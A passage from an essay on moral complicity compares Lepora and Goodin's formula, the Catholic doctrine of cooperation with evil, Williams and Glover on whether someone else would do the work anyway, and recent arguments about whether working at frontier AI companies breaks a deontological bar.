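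|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the company's safety plan | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Joins the team that makes its models stronger | 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 7 |

As a reviewer she contributes a little, because a better-looking plan may help the company release a model it should have held back. Her score is (1 × 100 × 0.01) + (1 × 0) = 1. On the capabilities team she contributes five times as much and has begun to share the company's wish to be first, so her score is (1 × 100 × 0.05) + (1 × 2) = 7.

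Changing one assumption can reverse the ranking. If the company could not release the model without an outside reviewer's approval, her review might deserve a CF of 0.2, and she would score 20, nearly three times as much as on the capabilities team. So a job's title doesn't settle how complicit someone is under the formula, and anyone judging a reviewer's complicity should find out what the company can do with the review.

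SP determines whether a disagreement about BF affects how the two jobs compare. If SP is 0 in both rows, the capabilities job is five times as bad as the review whether BF is 100 or 10. Two people who disagree sharply about how dangerous the company is could therefore agree about how the jobs compare. With SP at 2, they could not, because lowering BF to 10 changes the scores to 0.1 and 2.5, which makes the capabilities job 25 times as bad.

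That result points to a fault in the formula, which adds shared purpose without regard to how bad the wrong is. Wholeheartedly sharing a shoplifter's purpose would therefore add as much blame as wholeheartedly sharing a murderer's. Giving petty purposes low SP scores could fix this, but the formula would then count badness twice. The formula also has trouble with recklessness. If the company's wrong is that it takes terrible risks, it may have no wrongful purpose for anyone to share. The researcher might share its purpose of curing diseases, but that shouldn't add to her blame.

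Nobody knows whether a review contributes 0.01 or 0.001 to a reckless release, so a critic and a defender of the company could each choose numbers that support their side. Lepora and Goodin present the formula as a "decision heuristic" in the abstract of *On Complicity and Compromise*, and Slim, who admires the book, finds the framework "a bit clunky". The formula is most useful as a list of questions to ask and for showing when blame falls to zero.

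A high score would not mean that the researcher acted wrongly on balance either. The blame is pro tanto, and the formula leaves out any good she does, such as catching a flaw in the safety plan that everyone else would have missed. Lepora and Goodin weigh that good separately, and think it more honest to admit contributing to a wrong for the sake of something better than to claim pure intentions. Slim gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Slim expects some readers to find this approach too permissive or too concerned with consequences, particularly those who would refuse all dealings with certain regimes or industries.

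### The critics in the Journal of Medical Ethics

In 2017 the Journal of Medical Ethics carried a symposium on the book. Philippe Calain's *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2016) was more sympathetic than critical. He praised the book's precision but warned that readers new to humanitarian ethics might find it disconcerting to see aid work used as an example of complicity. He also cited research showing that humanitarian workers often face ethical difficulties, some of which leave them with a distressing sense of complicity. Such a feeling is poor evidence of how much anyone contributed, since a conscientious nurse may suffer more from it than the official who let the militia into the camp.

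In *Complicity and torture* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Henry Shue accepts that it can sometimes be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose, but he rejects one of Lepora and Goodin's main applications of that idea. They think that when a patient who is being tortured asks a doctor for treatment, she should respect his wishes even if treating him makes her complicit. Shue replies that modern psychological torture is meant to reduce its victim to the state of an infant, so the patient may be unable to decide anything. BioEdge's *The nuts and bolts of CIA torture* reports his conclusion that a doctor cannot ethically take even a minimal part in torture.

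In a reply with the same title as their book, *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin grant that the patient may fail the usual tests of decision-making capacity but deny that this settles what the doctor should do. If she turns him away on that ground, she abandons him to his torturers with no support. Her refusal may also reinforce their message that he is a helpless child, and so make her complicit in the torture. The usual substitutes for consent don't help much either, because she can't consult his family or be sure what is in his best interests.

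Shue's most troubling argument in *Complicity and torture* is that even if the doctor could judge the patient's real interests, the torturers control the situation so completely that she can do only what they require. If they decide when she sees the patient and what condition he must be in when she leaves, treating him at his request may be no different from treating him at theirs. Her lack of freedom would reduce her blame under the formula, but it would also remove most of the good that was supposed to justify her presence.

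## How does the Catholic doctrine of cooperation with evil sort the cases?

Catholic priests were judging cases like the torture doctor's centuries before medical journals took them up. When someone confessed to helping with another person's sin, the priest needed a way to decide whether the helper had sinned too. Most Catholic writers still start from the answer given by Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), who spent much of his life preaching and hearing confessions in the villages of southern Italy.

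Liguori divided cooperation in another's wrongdoing into formal and material. Formal cooperation "concurs in the bad will of the other", as the moral theologian Germain Grisez translates it in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, and is always a sin. Material cooperation concurs only in the other's bad action, which the cooperator does not intend. It is allowed if the cooperator's own act is good or neutral in itself and the cooperator has a legitimate reason for doing it. That reason must be weighty enough given the gravity of the other's sin and how closely the help is connected to it.

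"Formal" refers to an act's form, which is whatever makes it the act it is. Grisez takes that to be mainly the intention behind it. He imagines two police officers who keep protesters away from women entering an abortion clinic. George has money in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead, while Jane opposes abortion but fears for her job. They behave identically, but George cooperates formally and Jane only materially. Readers who see nothing wrong with abortion can imagine the officers keeping union organisers away from a sweatshop instead.

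The distinction does not require a belief in sin. Kissell (1995), in *Cooperation With Evil*, describes the accomplice's act as "non-violating" and incomplete. The act itself breaks no rule and could not do the harm alone, so any wrong in it comes from its connection to someone else's act. She would also extend the doctrine from wrongs to harms, to cover cases such as a prison doctor who takes part in a lawful execution.

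### Closeness, necessity and a good enough reason

Liguori's successors, who wrote the textbooks used in seminaries, divided material cooperation further, in terms that Cathleen Kaveny (2000) explains in *Appropriation of Evil*. Cooperation is immediate when the helper's outward behaviour is part of the wrong itself, and mediate when there is some distance between the two. Kaveny's example of immediate cooperation is Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress who joined her kidnappers in a bank robbery. Even if Hearst never intended the robbery, she was carrying it out. Mediate cooperation is proximate or remote, depending on how close it is to the wrong in time, place and the chain of causes. Help is also harder to justify if the wrongdoer cannot succeed without it.

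All of this bears on whether the helper has a proportionate reason, meaning one strong enough to justify the help. The bank teller under threat has one. Grisez's shorter treatment, *When Should One Cooperate with Those Who Are Doing Wrong?*, describes a gun-shop owner who learns that a regular customer is a contract killer but keeps selling to him for the profit. The owner doesn't intend the murders, so he cooperates only materially, but his profit is far too weak a reason to justify the sales.

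A person's alternatives also matter. A programmer whose work helps with a fraud has less reason to stay if she could easily find an honest job, and a man of sixty with a family to support has more reason than one who can afford to retire. Grisez denies that anyone can add up such considerations on a single scale, so he offers no formula like Lepora and Goodin's. He would have the programmer list the reasons on each side and check whether she is really staying because she likes her colleagues. Then she should ask whether she would accept the same treatment if she were one of the people being defrauded. Two honest people could follow these steps and still reach different conclusions.

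The doctrine also counts scandal against the helper. In theology, scandal means leading other people to do wrong, often by making the wrong look acceptable. A respected person's help can therefore be objectionable even if it makes no practical difference. The American bishops' 1994 directives on health care call for eliminating the possibility of scandal, which is a demanding standard because people can misunderstand any act. Grisez treats scandal as one bad side effect to weigh among others. Kevin Flannery, in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, thinks the better remedy for an act that only looks wrong is to explain clearly why it isn't.

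Grisez lists several other side effects that helpers tend to overlook. Pedro buys vegetables for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat their migrant workers. If he campaigns against the mistreatment, nobody will take him seriously while he keeps placing orders, and in time the mistreatment may bother him less. Helen, a secretary, types letters she knows contain lies. At first she only corrects the grammar. Then, wanting to get ahead, she suggests a change that makes a lie more convincing, and her cooperation becomes formal.

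### The servant and the ladder

The classic test case is a servant whose master wants help reaching a woman. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a proposition, the fifty-first on his list, about a servant who knowingly lets his master climb on his shoulders through a window to violate a virgin, and who often carries the ladder or opens the gate for him. According to the proposition, the servant commits no mortal sin if he acts from fear of notable harm, such as ill treatment, angry looks or dismissal. The proposition did not mention death threats.

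Liguori worked through the servant's tasks and changed his mind about several of them. He held that a servant may never write or carry love letters to his master's mistress, even out of grave fear, because the letters foster the affair. He held that acting as a lookout for a thief or an assassin was also formal cooperation, and that even the threat of death could not excuse it.

On other tasks, Liguori became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, as his own list of revised opinions, the *Elenchus Quaestionum*, records. In his first edition he cited authors who let a servant drive his master to a brothel simply because driving was his job, but he later required at least the fear of serious harm. He had also cited authors who let the servant take the mistress presents of food and drink, which he later refused to allow. The first edition forbade a servant to hold the ladder, or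 to offer his shoulders, even in fear of death, but Liguori later withdrew that answer. Flannery quotes the revised passage's principle that another person's wickedness cannot turn a neutral action of yours into an intrinsically evil one. Holding a ladder is neutral, which suggests that the servant may hold it to save his life, though not to avoid angry looks.

The master's purpose is to violate a virgin in the pope's proposition, but only fornication in Liguori's question about the ladder. If the woman is expecting the master, many modern readers will think there is no wrong for the servant to share in. If he means to rape her, the wrong is so grave that even the servant's fear for his life may not be a proportionate reason for helping.

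### Three jobs at a heater company

The same questions apply to modern employees. Suppose a company sells gas heaters with a green light marked "air safe". The managers know that the heaters can leak carbon monoxide, and they have the light wired to stay on whatever the air is like. A cleaner, an accountant and the designer who wires the light also know this.

Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, analyses a similar company, a carmaker that fits its cars with devices to cheat emissions rules. The executive who orders the devices enjoys breaking the law. The subordinate who has them installed dislikes the plan but obeys because she fears for her career. Farrell still classes her as a formal cooperator because she chose to have the devices installed, which is part of what the executive intends. The sales staff's cooperation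 is material because their work makes sense without the devices.

On Farrell's approach the heater company's employees come out like this:

| Job | Kind of cooperation | Closeness | Necessity | What could justify staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Material | Remote | Anyone could do it | Needing the wage |
| Accountant | Material | Nearer, since paying suppliers keeps the heaters coming | Hard to replace for a few weeks | A serious reason, such as a family to support and no other work |
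| Designer | Formal | Part of the deception itself | The light will not deceive anyone until somebody wires it | Nothing |

An accountant who disguises payments to poisoned customers to keep the leaks secret belongs in the bottom row with the designer. So does a cleaner who shreds the test results to keep them from an inspector. If an accountant is well known for her honesty, and shops stock the heater because she vouches for the company, the scandal counts against her staying even if she never handles a false record.

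The table shows that the cleaner may keep her job but lists no further duties for her. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* argues that the textbooks' tolerance of material cooperation should be balanced by a duty to take concrete steps against the suffering involved. For instance, the cleaner might send the test results to a newspaper.

A duty to cut every tie would go too far in the other direction. Kaveny (2007) considered whether Catholics who oppose abortion could keep giving to Amnesty International. She thought the traditional test probably allowed it, though a more radical "prophetic witness" might not. But she asked who would take up the cause of refugees and victims of torture if everyone became a prophet against abortion.

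### What counts as intending the wrong

The designer can say that she only meant to connect a lamp to a battery and collect her salary, and that she would be glad if the light never misled a customer. If that makes her cooperation material, almost anyone can escape the absolute ban on formal cooperation by describing their intentions narrowly enough.

Grisez replies that a person intends the means she chooses as well as the end she hopes for, even if she intensely dislikes the means. In one of his examples, Christine runs a temping agency and finds prostitution repugnant. To win a contract, she arranges for an escort service to supply a client with "hostesses", and she passes the bills along under another name. Her plan works only if the escort service does what she deplores, so she intends it. A similar test of the designer's defence is whether she would have failed at her task if the light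 had gone out when the air was bad. The managers would have sent the light back to her, so the deception was part of what she set out to make.

The American bishops tried to address the same worry with the idea of "implicit" formal cooperation. On their account, a helper who denies intending the wrong still cooperates formally if nothing else can distinguish the object of her act from the wrongdoer's. Grisez objects that this judges her from the outside, when the question is what she chose. He also finds the bishops' text contradictory, because it makes some cooperation both material and formal. His criticism of the wording seems fair. But an outsider can judge the designer only by her behaviour and her own account of it, and her account is less reliable than her behaviour.

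Flannery thinks that much of this argument rests on a misreading of Liguori. Many writers, some citing Liguori, say that people cooperate formally only if they share the wrongdoer's intention. But the servant who carries the love letters in fear need not want the affair to continue, and Liguori still called his cooperation formal. Grisez translates Liguori's definition as "concurs in" the bad will, while Flannery translates it as "contributes to", which is broader. He argues that a wrongdoer's will gives a purpose to everything arranged around the deed, and that anyone who takes a place in that arrangement cooperates formally.

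In Flannery's example, a medical student who opposes abortion cooperates formally when he hands the surgeon instruments during an abortion because he would otherwise fail his internship. A receptionist who keeps visitors out of the room, as he would during any operation, cooperates only materially, because his work makes sense whatever is happening inside. A second receptionist who does the same work but is committed to the abortion going ahead cooperates formally.

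Kaveny also calls a student like this a clear case of formal cooperation. Grisez, however, describes medical residents under similar pressure as cooperating materially. The disagreement has continued in the journals. *Shared Intention and Cooperation with Evil* (2018) responds to an essay by Charles Capps that defended a stringent reading of Liguori against a permissive one.

Flannery's reading fits the love letters better, but he admits that Liguori is not consistent. Liguori called carrying a present intrinsically evil and carrying a ladder neutral, though carrying a present seems no worse in itself. If another person's wickedness can't change the nature of one's act, the reluctant student's cooperation should be material too. Flannery prefers to go back to Thomas Aquinas, who had no separate theory of cooperation and asked who was responsible for an injustice and what they owed the victim.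 He complains that the later doctrine is only about the helper and the wrongdoer, and leaves out the person they injure. A customer poisoned by the heater might well care more about compensation than about whether the accountant's help was proximate.

A different problem arises when the wrongdoer intends no harm. Suppose the heater company never faked a light but put an untested heater on sale because testing was expensive. Nobody wants customers poisoned, so it is hard to see what bad intention the designer could share. In *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, Watt (2021) describes a spy who distracts an enemy soldier by letting him find a lever that the soldier wrongly believes will release gas on civilians. The soldier doesn't want to kill anyone and just likes pulling levers. Wanting to pull a lever is harmless in itself, but choosing to pull it is wrong if he thinks people will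 die and has no good reason to do it. Watt says the spy cooperates formally, even though the lever does nothing, because he intends the soldier to make that choice.

By the same reasoning, a designer who wants the untested heater on sale this winter intends the reckless choice itself. An engineer who builds a leak sensor and argues for delaying the sale does not intend it, though her sensor may still help the company sell heaters. Watt's extension seems right to me, because without it the doctrine would be more lenient about indifference than about malice, even though indifference probably kills more people.

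Watt is just as strict when the motive is good. She argues that someone who advises a gunman to aim only at the legs cooperates formally, even if the advice saves a life, because the adviser intends him to shoot somebody. Telling him not to aim at the head would be different. On that view, Lepora's answer to the soldier who asked about condoms is defensible only if she meant to stop him infecting someone and did not intend him to commit the rape in a safer way. Few people in her position could say confidently which they had meant, and it seems odd that the moral verdict should depend on it.

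In most cases, whether cooperation is formal or material matters less than the length of the dispute suggests. Even if the designer's cooperation is material, she still needs a proportionate reason for giving close and necessary help to a company that poisons people in their homes, and her salary is not one. The classification is decisive only for someone who has a very strong reason, such as the student whose career is at stake or the servant whose life is.

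### Benefiting from a wrong already done

Liguori's categories apply to people whose acts help a wrongdoer. In *Appropriation of Evil*, Kaveny describes the reverse case, in which a wrongdoer's act helps someone else do something worthwhile. She calls this appropriation of evil. Her examples include a scientist who wants to use data from Nazi experiments, a shopper who buys a dress that is cheap because children made it, and a worker offered a promotion that would have gone to a colleague if the employer had not unjustly fired him.

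The scientist can't contribute to experiments that ended in 1945, so the usual objection to cooperation does not apply. Kaveny thinks there may still be something wrong, because what people do shapes their character, and someone who builds on a wrong may come to take it less seriously. Buying the dress is a mixed case. The shopper appropriates the work already done, but her money also gives the manufacturer a reason to order more, and to that extent she cooperates with future wrongdoing.

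Watt uses Kaveny's idea to show how such objections can weaken. A daughter should not let her father pay her college fees with the proceeds of his crimes, because he may have committed the crimes to pay those fees and will think she accepts what he did. If he leaves her the money when he dies, she can no longer give him that impression, and taking it may be permissible. Watt is even less sure that it would be wrong for the daughter's children to inherit what is left. Watt does not discuss the people the father took the money from, who may still want it back.

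## Can taking part be wrong when it does more good than refusing?

In the seminary textbooks, a helper can offer a serious reason in his defense, such as fear for his life or a family to support. Someone who takes a job she disapproves of may have a bolder defense, which is that less harm will happen if she does the work than if someone else does. If she is right, refusing looks like a way of keeping her own conscience clear while letting other people suffer more harm.

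### George and the weapons laboratory

The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the post will certainly go to a rival who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this rival's zeal alarms him.

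A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would tell George to accept the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams disagrees, but not simply because weapons research is bad. Schummer (2018) argues in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* that such research is wrong by utilitarian standards as well as by stricter ones. A utilitarian could accept this argument and still tell George to take the job, because the research will happen with or without him.

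Williams objects instead to the idea of responsibility behind the advice. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George would be responsible for his rival's discoveries. Williams accepts that those discoveries would result from George's refusal, but only in the sense that they would not otherwise have happened. George would not have made the rival do anything. In a companion case, an army captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot offers to spare nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying.

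People also build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing chemical weapons might be one of George's. A utilitarian has to add it to the sum as one source of satisfaction among many. Whether George may act on it then depends on how ambitious his rival is, though the two may never have met. Williams finds it absurd to demand that someone set aside a conviction at the centre of his life because another person's plans have changed the sum. Such a demand separates him from his own reasons for acting, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness.

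Williams's point is that George's reluctance expresses a judgement that the work is wrong. A utilitarian can count the misery George would feel at work, but she would have to call it irrational, since on her view he has done the right thing, and one man's misery will seldom outweigh much. Calling him squeamish doesn't answer his judgement, because it invites him to treat his conscience as merely an unpleasant feeling.

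Williams doesn't think integrity always wins. He supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, and he leaves it largely open why integrity should count for less there. The stakes must be part of the explanation. If Jim refuses, nineteen people he could have saved will certainly die, and they are standing in front of him, begging him to accept. If George refuses, a rival will speed up the research, but Williams doesn't say by how much, and the programme might never produce a usable weapon. Many people would admire George for refusing if the difference were a few months, but they might think again if he could have made sure that the weapon never worked.

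### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist view, held by utilitarians among others, that acts should be judged by their results in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He calls the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the remark that puzzled John Gardner about letting the lie come into the world, but not through oneself. Glover thinks a person who follows this principle even when doing so has worse results is too possessive about her own virtue. He compares her to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who has gone to a lake of fire after a wicked life. Her guardian angel begins to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks.

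Glover also denies that people lose their integrity by overruling a moral feeling. Someone might feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what they contribute to medicine, and decide that her first reaction was excessive. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday, and he does well to ignore the feeling, though it may be just like a believer's guilt. Our admiration for people who refuse doesn't show that they chose correctly either, since we can admire a person's character while thinking her mistaken. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think he had a good trait to an excessive degree. If Jim said that an article by Bernard Williams had convinced him to keep his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, Glover would think he cared too much about his own virtue.

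The joke works against a man who refuses for the sake of his integrity, but George may refuse because he thinks making poison gas is wrong. His integrity then consists in acting on that belief. Glover also objects that the Solzhenitsyn principle relies on a doubtful moral difference between acting and failing to act. This objection only partly applies to Williams, who rests his case on the difference between one's own projects and other people's. But Glover is right that a sincere conviction can be mistaken. If the rival's work would kill thousands whom George could have saved, those people have more at stake in George's decision than he does.

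### How often someone else really will

Glover points out that the plea would excuse working as a hired killer, running a gas chamber or torturing prisoners for the police, since somebody else can always be found to do these jobs. Most people don't take the plea seriously in such cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if only consequences count.

Glover first separates the argument that someone else would do the job anyway from the excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the bandits still leave with all the food. Glover concludes that each has still done a hundredth of the harm to each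 villager. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle rebuts an employee who says that her part in a company's pollution is invisible. It doesn't rebut George's older friend, who argues that someone else would take the job if George refused, not that George's share would be tiny.

Glover answers him by looking at the other effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for useful research, which the other applicants might never have chosen. Her refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect her, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she takes the post intending to work as slowly as she can without being sacked, she will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to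 the rest of her life. She may also come to despise herself, however good her reasons were, and people who despise themselves find it harder to behave well.

Williams distrusts appeals to side effects like these. He thinks utilitarians accept flimsy guesses about remote effects when the guesses support the respectable answer, but would demand far better evidence for an unconventional one. Glover concedes that side effects won't always favour refusal. A scientist might have a large family, no influence over anyone and almost no hope of other work. George's situation is similar, so side effects may not favour refusal in his case either.

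The argument that someone worse would otherwise do the work can fail if the post might stay empty. Suppose a chemist would do 100 units of harm in a weapons post and her likely replacement would do 110. If she refuses, there is a one in five chance that the post stays empty, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 110 = 88 units, which is less than the 100 she would do herself. She should therefore refuse if she wants the least expected harm, even though the replacement would probably get the job and do more harm in it than she would.

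The break-even point comes when the chance of the post being filled, multiplied by 110, equals 100. That chance is 100/110, or about 91%. So if the post would stay empty more than one time in eleven, refusing does less harm. The threshold depends on how much worse the replacement is:

| Harm the replacement would do | Refusing does less harm if the post would stay empty more than |
|---|---|
| 105 | 1 time in 21 |
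| 110 | 1 time in 11 |
| 150 | 1 time in 3 |
| 200 | 1 time in 2 |

A person who is only slightly better than her rival therefore has to be nearly certain that he would take her place. This is a problem for the usual plea, in which the applicant sees herself as doing much the same work a little more gently. A delay in filling the post has the same effect as leaving it empty for that time. If the job lasts two years and the laboratory takes five months to find somebody else, the replacement has only nineteen of the twenty-four months in which to do harm, and the harm he does falls from 110 to about 87.

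Her other options also affect the calculation. If she could do 10 units of good in another job, refusing leads to the same net harm as accepting when the replacement is certain to come, because 110 − 10 = 100. This assumes that the replacement would have done nothing useful elsewhere, which Glover suspects is true of most applicants. But he might do harm elsewhere. Suppose that if she takes the post, he has a one-in-five chance of filling a similar post at another laboratory that would otherwise have stayed empty. Accepting then leads to 100 + (0.2 × 110) = 122 units of expected harm, more than if she had let him have the first job.

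Accepting can also lead to less harm than refusing. If the chemist could stop colleagues from doing 15 units of harm that her replacement would have allowed, her total would fall to 85, just below the 88 from refusing. But she would need to know how the laboratory recruits, what her rival would do with his time and how much influence a newcomer has. George's information on the first two comes from the older chemist, who wants him to take the job.

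One refusal may also lead to others. Glover describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same way, as when people lose confidence in a currency because others are selling it. If several good chemists turn down a laboratory, the next one could be harder to recruit. A single refusal may not start a spiral, and nobody can say in advance where one begins. Still, someone who treats the number of willing replacements as fixed overlooks that it depends on the choices of people like her.

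### Harmful jobs taken to do good elsewhere

Some people take a harmful job for a benefit that has little to do with the work, such as money to donate. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once encouraged some of its readers to take highly paid jobs in finance and give away much of their salaries. But its *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) advises against any career that directly causes serious harm, even if the benefits seem greater than the harm.

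The article gives consequentialists this advice too. Even if somebody else would have taken the post, a harmful job can damage the reputation of a person and her friends, coarsen her character and make the work seem acceptable to others who won't use it for good. She is also likely to overestimate the benefits. People overrate their own plans, and a plan that looks exceptionally good is more likely than most to have been misjudged. And she can't be sure that only consequences matter. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers that the article cites, under a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

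The article allows exceptions to its advice. As a rough guide, it suggests that benefits 100 times larger than the harm may override the usual moral objections, though people might set the figure anywhere between 10 and 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, a ratio of 2 to 5 might be enough. The article makes an exception for Schindler, whose profits protected about 1,200 workers and who deliberately made fewer munitions than he could have.

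Its worked example is a financier who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a charity that prevents malaria. The article estimates that the donation saves about seven lives a year and does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans. It cites two rough estimates of the harm an average finance job does, $42,000 and $70,000 a year, so the good is more than fifty times the harm. That is still less than a hundred times, and the article also considers how the harm comes about. It accepts outwitting rich investors who know the risks, but not deceiving people to sell them mortgages, however much the seller gives to charity.

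Averages can hide the harm done by particular jobs. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre cites a man named Allen, who says he spent more than thirty years on Wall Street. He thinks everyone who turned mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they ever earned to undo the damage. The post argues that William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, knew about the harm in such jobs but wrongly discounted it because somebody else would have done it.

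The result of the ratio test depends on whether harm that would have happened anyway is counted. Suppose the weapons chemist is certain to be replaced if she refuses. Counted in full, she does 100 units of harm to prevent 110, a ratio of 1.1, which fails every version of the test. If she counts only the difference she makes, she does no harm on balance and passes. The article doesn't make clear which count to use. It says its estimates for finance may be too high because they don't fully allow for replaceability, but it also lists weapons development among the jobs that are probably ruled out.

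A small net benefit may not justify taking part. A discussion of philanthropic lawyers from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) compares a career that does new harm as a side effect to a bombing raid, and calls it implausible that a pilot may cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others. The chemist could object that her victims, unlike the pilot's, would have died anyway. But her gas may kill different people from her rival's, and someone who dies from hers but would have escaped the rival's can hardly be expected to accept that her work did no harm. Gardner similarly would not let a woman who lent a burglar tools discount the harm on the ground that he could have done without them. It seems better to judge what the chemist has done to people by all the harm her work causes, even if the difference she makes is the right figure for predicting how many will suffer.

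### Can a rule forbid it anyway?

Anyone who finds these calculations too easy to manipulate might prefer a rule against taking part at all. Scott Alexander looks for one in *What Deontological Bars?*. He asks why someone who wants the best results, but accepts a few hard limits on how to get them, shouldn't assassinate an elected leader whose policies will kill thousands. For any leader, some gun owner believes this, and most of them are wrong. A few may be right, but far more people think they can foresee the results of an assassination than actually can, so a country stays safe only if everybody refrains, including the rare good forecaster.

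The same reasoning applies to harmful jobs. Many applicants will believe they are gentler than the next candidate, and they can't all be right. Glover also worries that if people generally accepted that they may do harmful work whenever it makes no difference, many would deceive themselves in their own favour. He is prepared to let consequentialists keep such exceptions secret, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had suggested. But a secret exception is little help to an employer or colleague who wants to know what to expect of someone, and a person relying on one would find it hard to check her use of it against anyone else's judgement.

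Alexander first tries the familiar rule of acting as though everybody would do the same. It forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. War would end if every country disarmed, but the result would be a catastrophe if Ukraine alone did so. Glover made the same objection in 1975 about a country caught in a balance of threats, and he added a difficulty from the philosopher David Lyons. If the scientist asks what would happen if all scientists did weapons work, the answer is alarming. If she describes her situation fully, she has to ask what would happen if scientists accepted such work only when an equally able person would otherwise do it, and the answer is much the same as if she had asked only about herself. So the test either adds nothing or requires her to ignore facts about other people that may be vital.

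Alexander then tries a second rule, that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works. If no country had an army, building the first one would be wrong, but Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have them. But people who want to break a norm will seize on any violation as proof that it has collapsed. Alexander doesn't think Republicans would be entitled to retaliate even if one of the recent attempts to kill Donald Trump had succeeded. The rule is also too weak. Mild exaggeration is everywhere online, so he could exaggerate a good charity's merits on his blog to raise more money for it without breaking a working norm, but he still thinks he shouldn't.

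Alexander's final version forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, except that a person may break a norm that has failed if keeping it would mean cooperating while an enemy takes advantage of her. Ukraine qualifies for the exception, but the blogger doesn't, because other people's exaggerations aren't directed at him and he can survive without copying them. Alexander then asks whether losing 10% of his subscribers by being honest would change the answer. He decides it wouldn't, but he can't say how large a loss would, and he isn't sure that any would.

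He applies this reasoning to the dispute over AI companies. He says a norm against supporting them has clearly broken down, since they employ tens of thousands of people and have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. He also sees no other group that has refrained from supporting the worst companies and would be betrayed by those who support the better ones. He concludes that people who work with the companies are not currently breaking a deontological bar. He reaches the same conclusion about the campaigners for a pause, whose critics fear that mass politics will draw in dishonest or violent allies. But he admits that the same reasoning would allow someone to become a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. He thinks that refusing that job on principle would require acting as if everybody would follow one's rule while knowing that they won't, which raises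 the problem of disarmament again.

### The slightly less brutal guard

The admission is serious, but it follows from Alexander's second rule, not his last. When he judges the AI companies, he asks only whether the norm is still unbroken. Under the final version, a broken norm isn't enough. The would-be guard must also show that an enemy would exploit his refusal, as Russia would exploit Ukraine's disarmament. The other guards are not competing with him, and he loses nothing by staying at home. The prisoners do lose something if he refuses, but if he would be 90% as brutal as the average guard, the difference is only 10%. Alexander thought the same 10% too small to excuse exaggeration on a blog, so it would be strange if it excused beating people.

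Reading the rule this way also changes the argument about AI companies. A supporter can no longer defend her support by pointing to how many others already work there. She has to argue that if careful people stay away, reckless companies will win the race and everyone will lose as a result, which would put her in something like Ukraine's position. She may be able to argue that, but critics can dispute both her account of the race and how much her support changes it.

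Even without a rule, the guard's plea is weaker than it looks. If he would do 90 units of harm and an average guard would do 100, he needs to be more than 90% sure that the camp would replace him, and a camp short of staff might not. He also has to keep his harm down to 90 units while working with colleagues who may despise him for it and superiors who can order him to do worse.

But suppose the guard would certainly be replaced if he refused, and he really would remain a little gentler. Alexander's approach has trouble explaining why taking part is still wrong, because it treats deontological bars as arrangements that keep people from undermining one another, and such an arrangement has little point once nobody else observes it. A more natural explanation is that the prisoner has a right not to be beaten. He keeps that right even if other guards ignore it, and each blow gives him a complaint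 against the guard who strikes it. A country can keep an army for defence without violating anyone's rights, so national disarmament is not a counterexample.

The prisoners might still prefer the gentler guard, just as the villagers begged Jim to shoot. Their preference would matter a great deal if he could save most of them, and a guard who smuggled out prisoners would be more like Schindler than like the other guards. It matters less if he only gives them nine blows instead of ten. The explanation from rights also doesn't justify a ban on all involvement. The guard commits the abuse himself, while an accountant or outside adviser only contributes to what others do, so ruling out his job doesn't by itself rule out theirs.

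### Does the bar depend on what the person believes?

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, argues that the supposed bar against working for frontier AI labs binds only people who themselves believe their company has a fairly high chance of causing great harm. It holds that both camps in the AI quarrel leave out this condition. Nobody thinks there is a bar against working for a company that uses AI to help puppies, and the supposed bar applies to frontier labs because they might cause something like human extinction. Workers needn't believe that the work is forbidden, but they must believe the facts that would make it so. If the danger alone were enough, the post argues, the bar would really be a judgement of consequences. On this view, someone who thinks a lab worker has underestimated the danger should tell her that, and not accuse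 her of breaking a rule that doesn't apply to her unless she believes the danger is that great.

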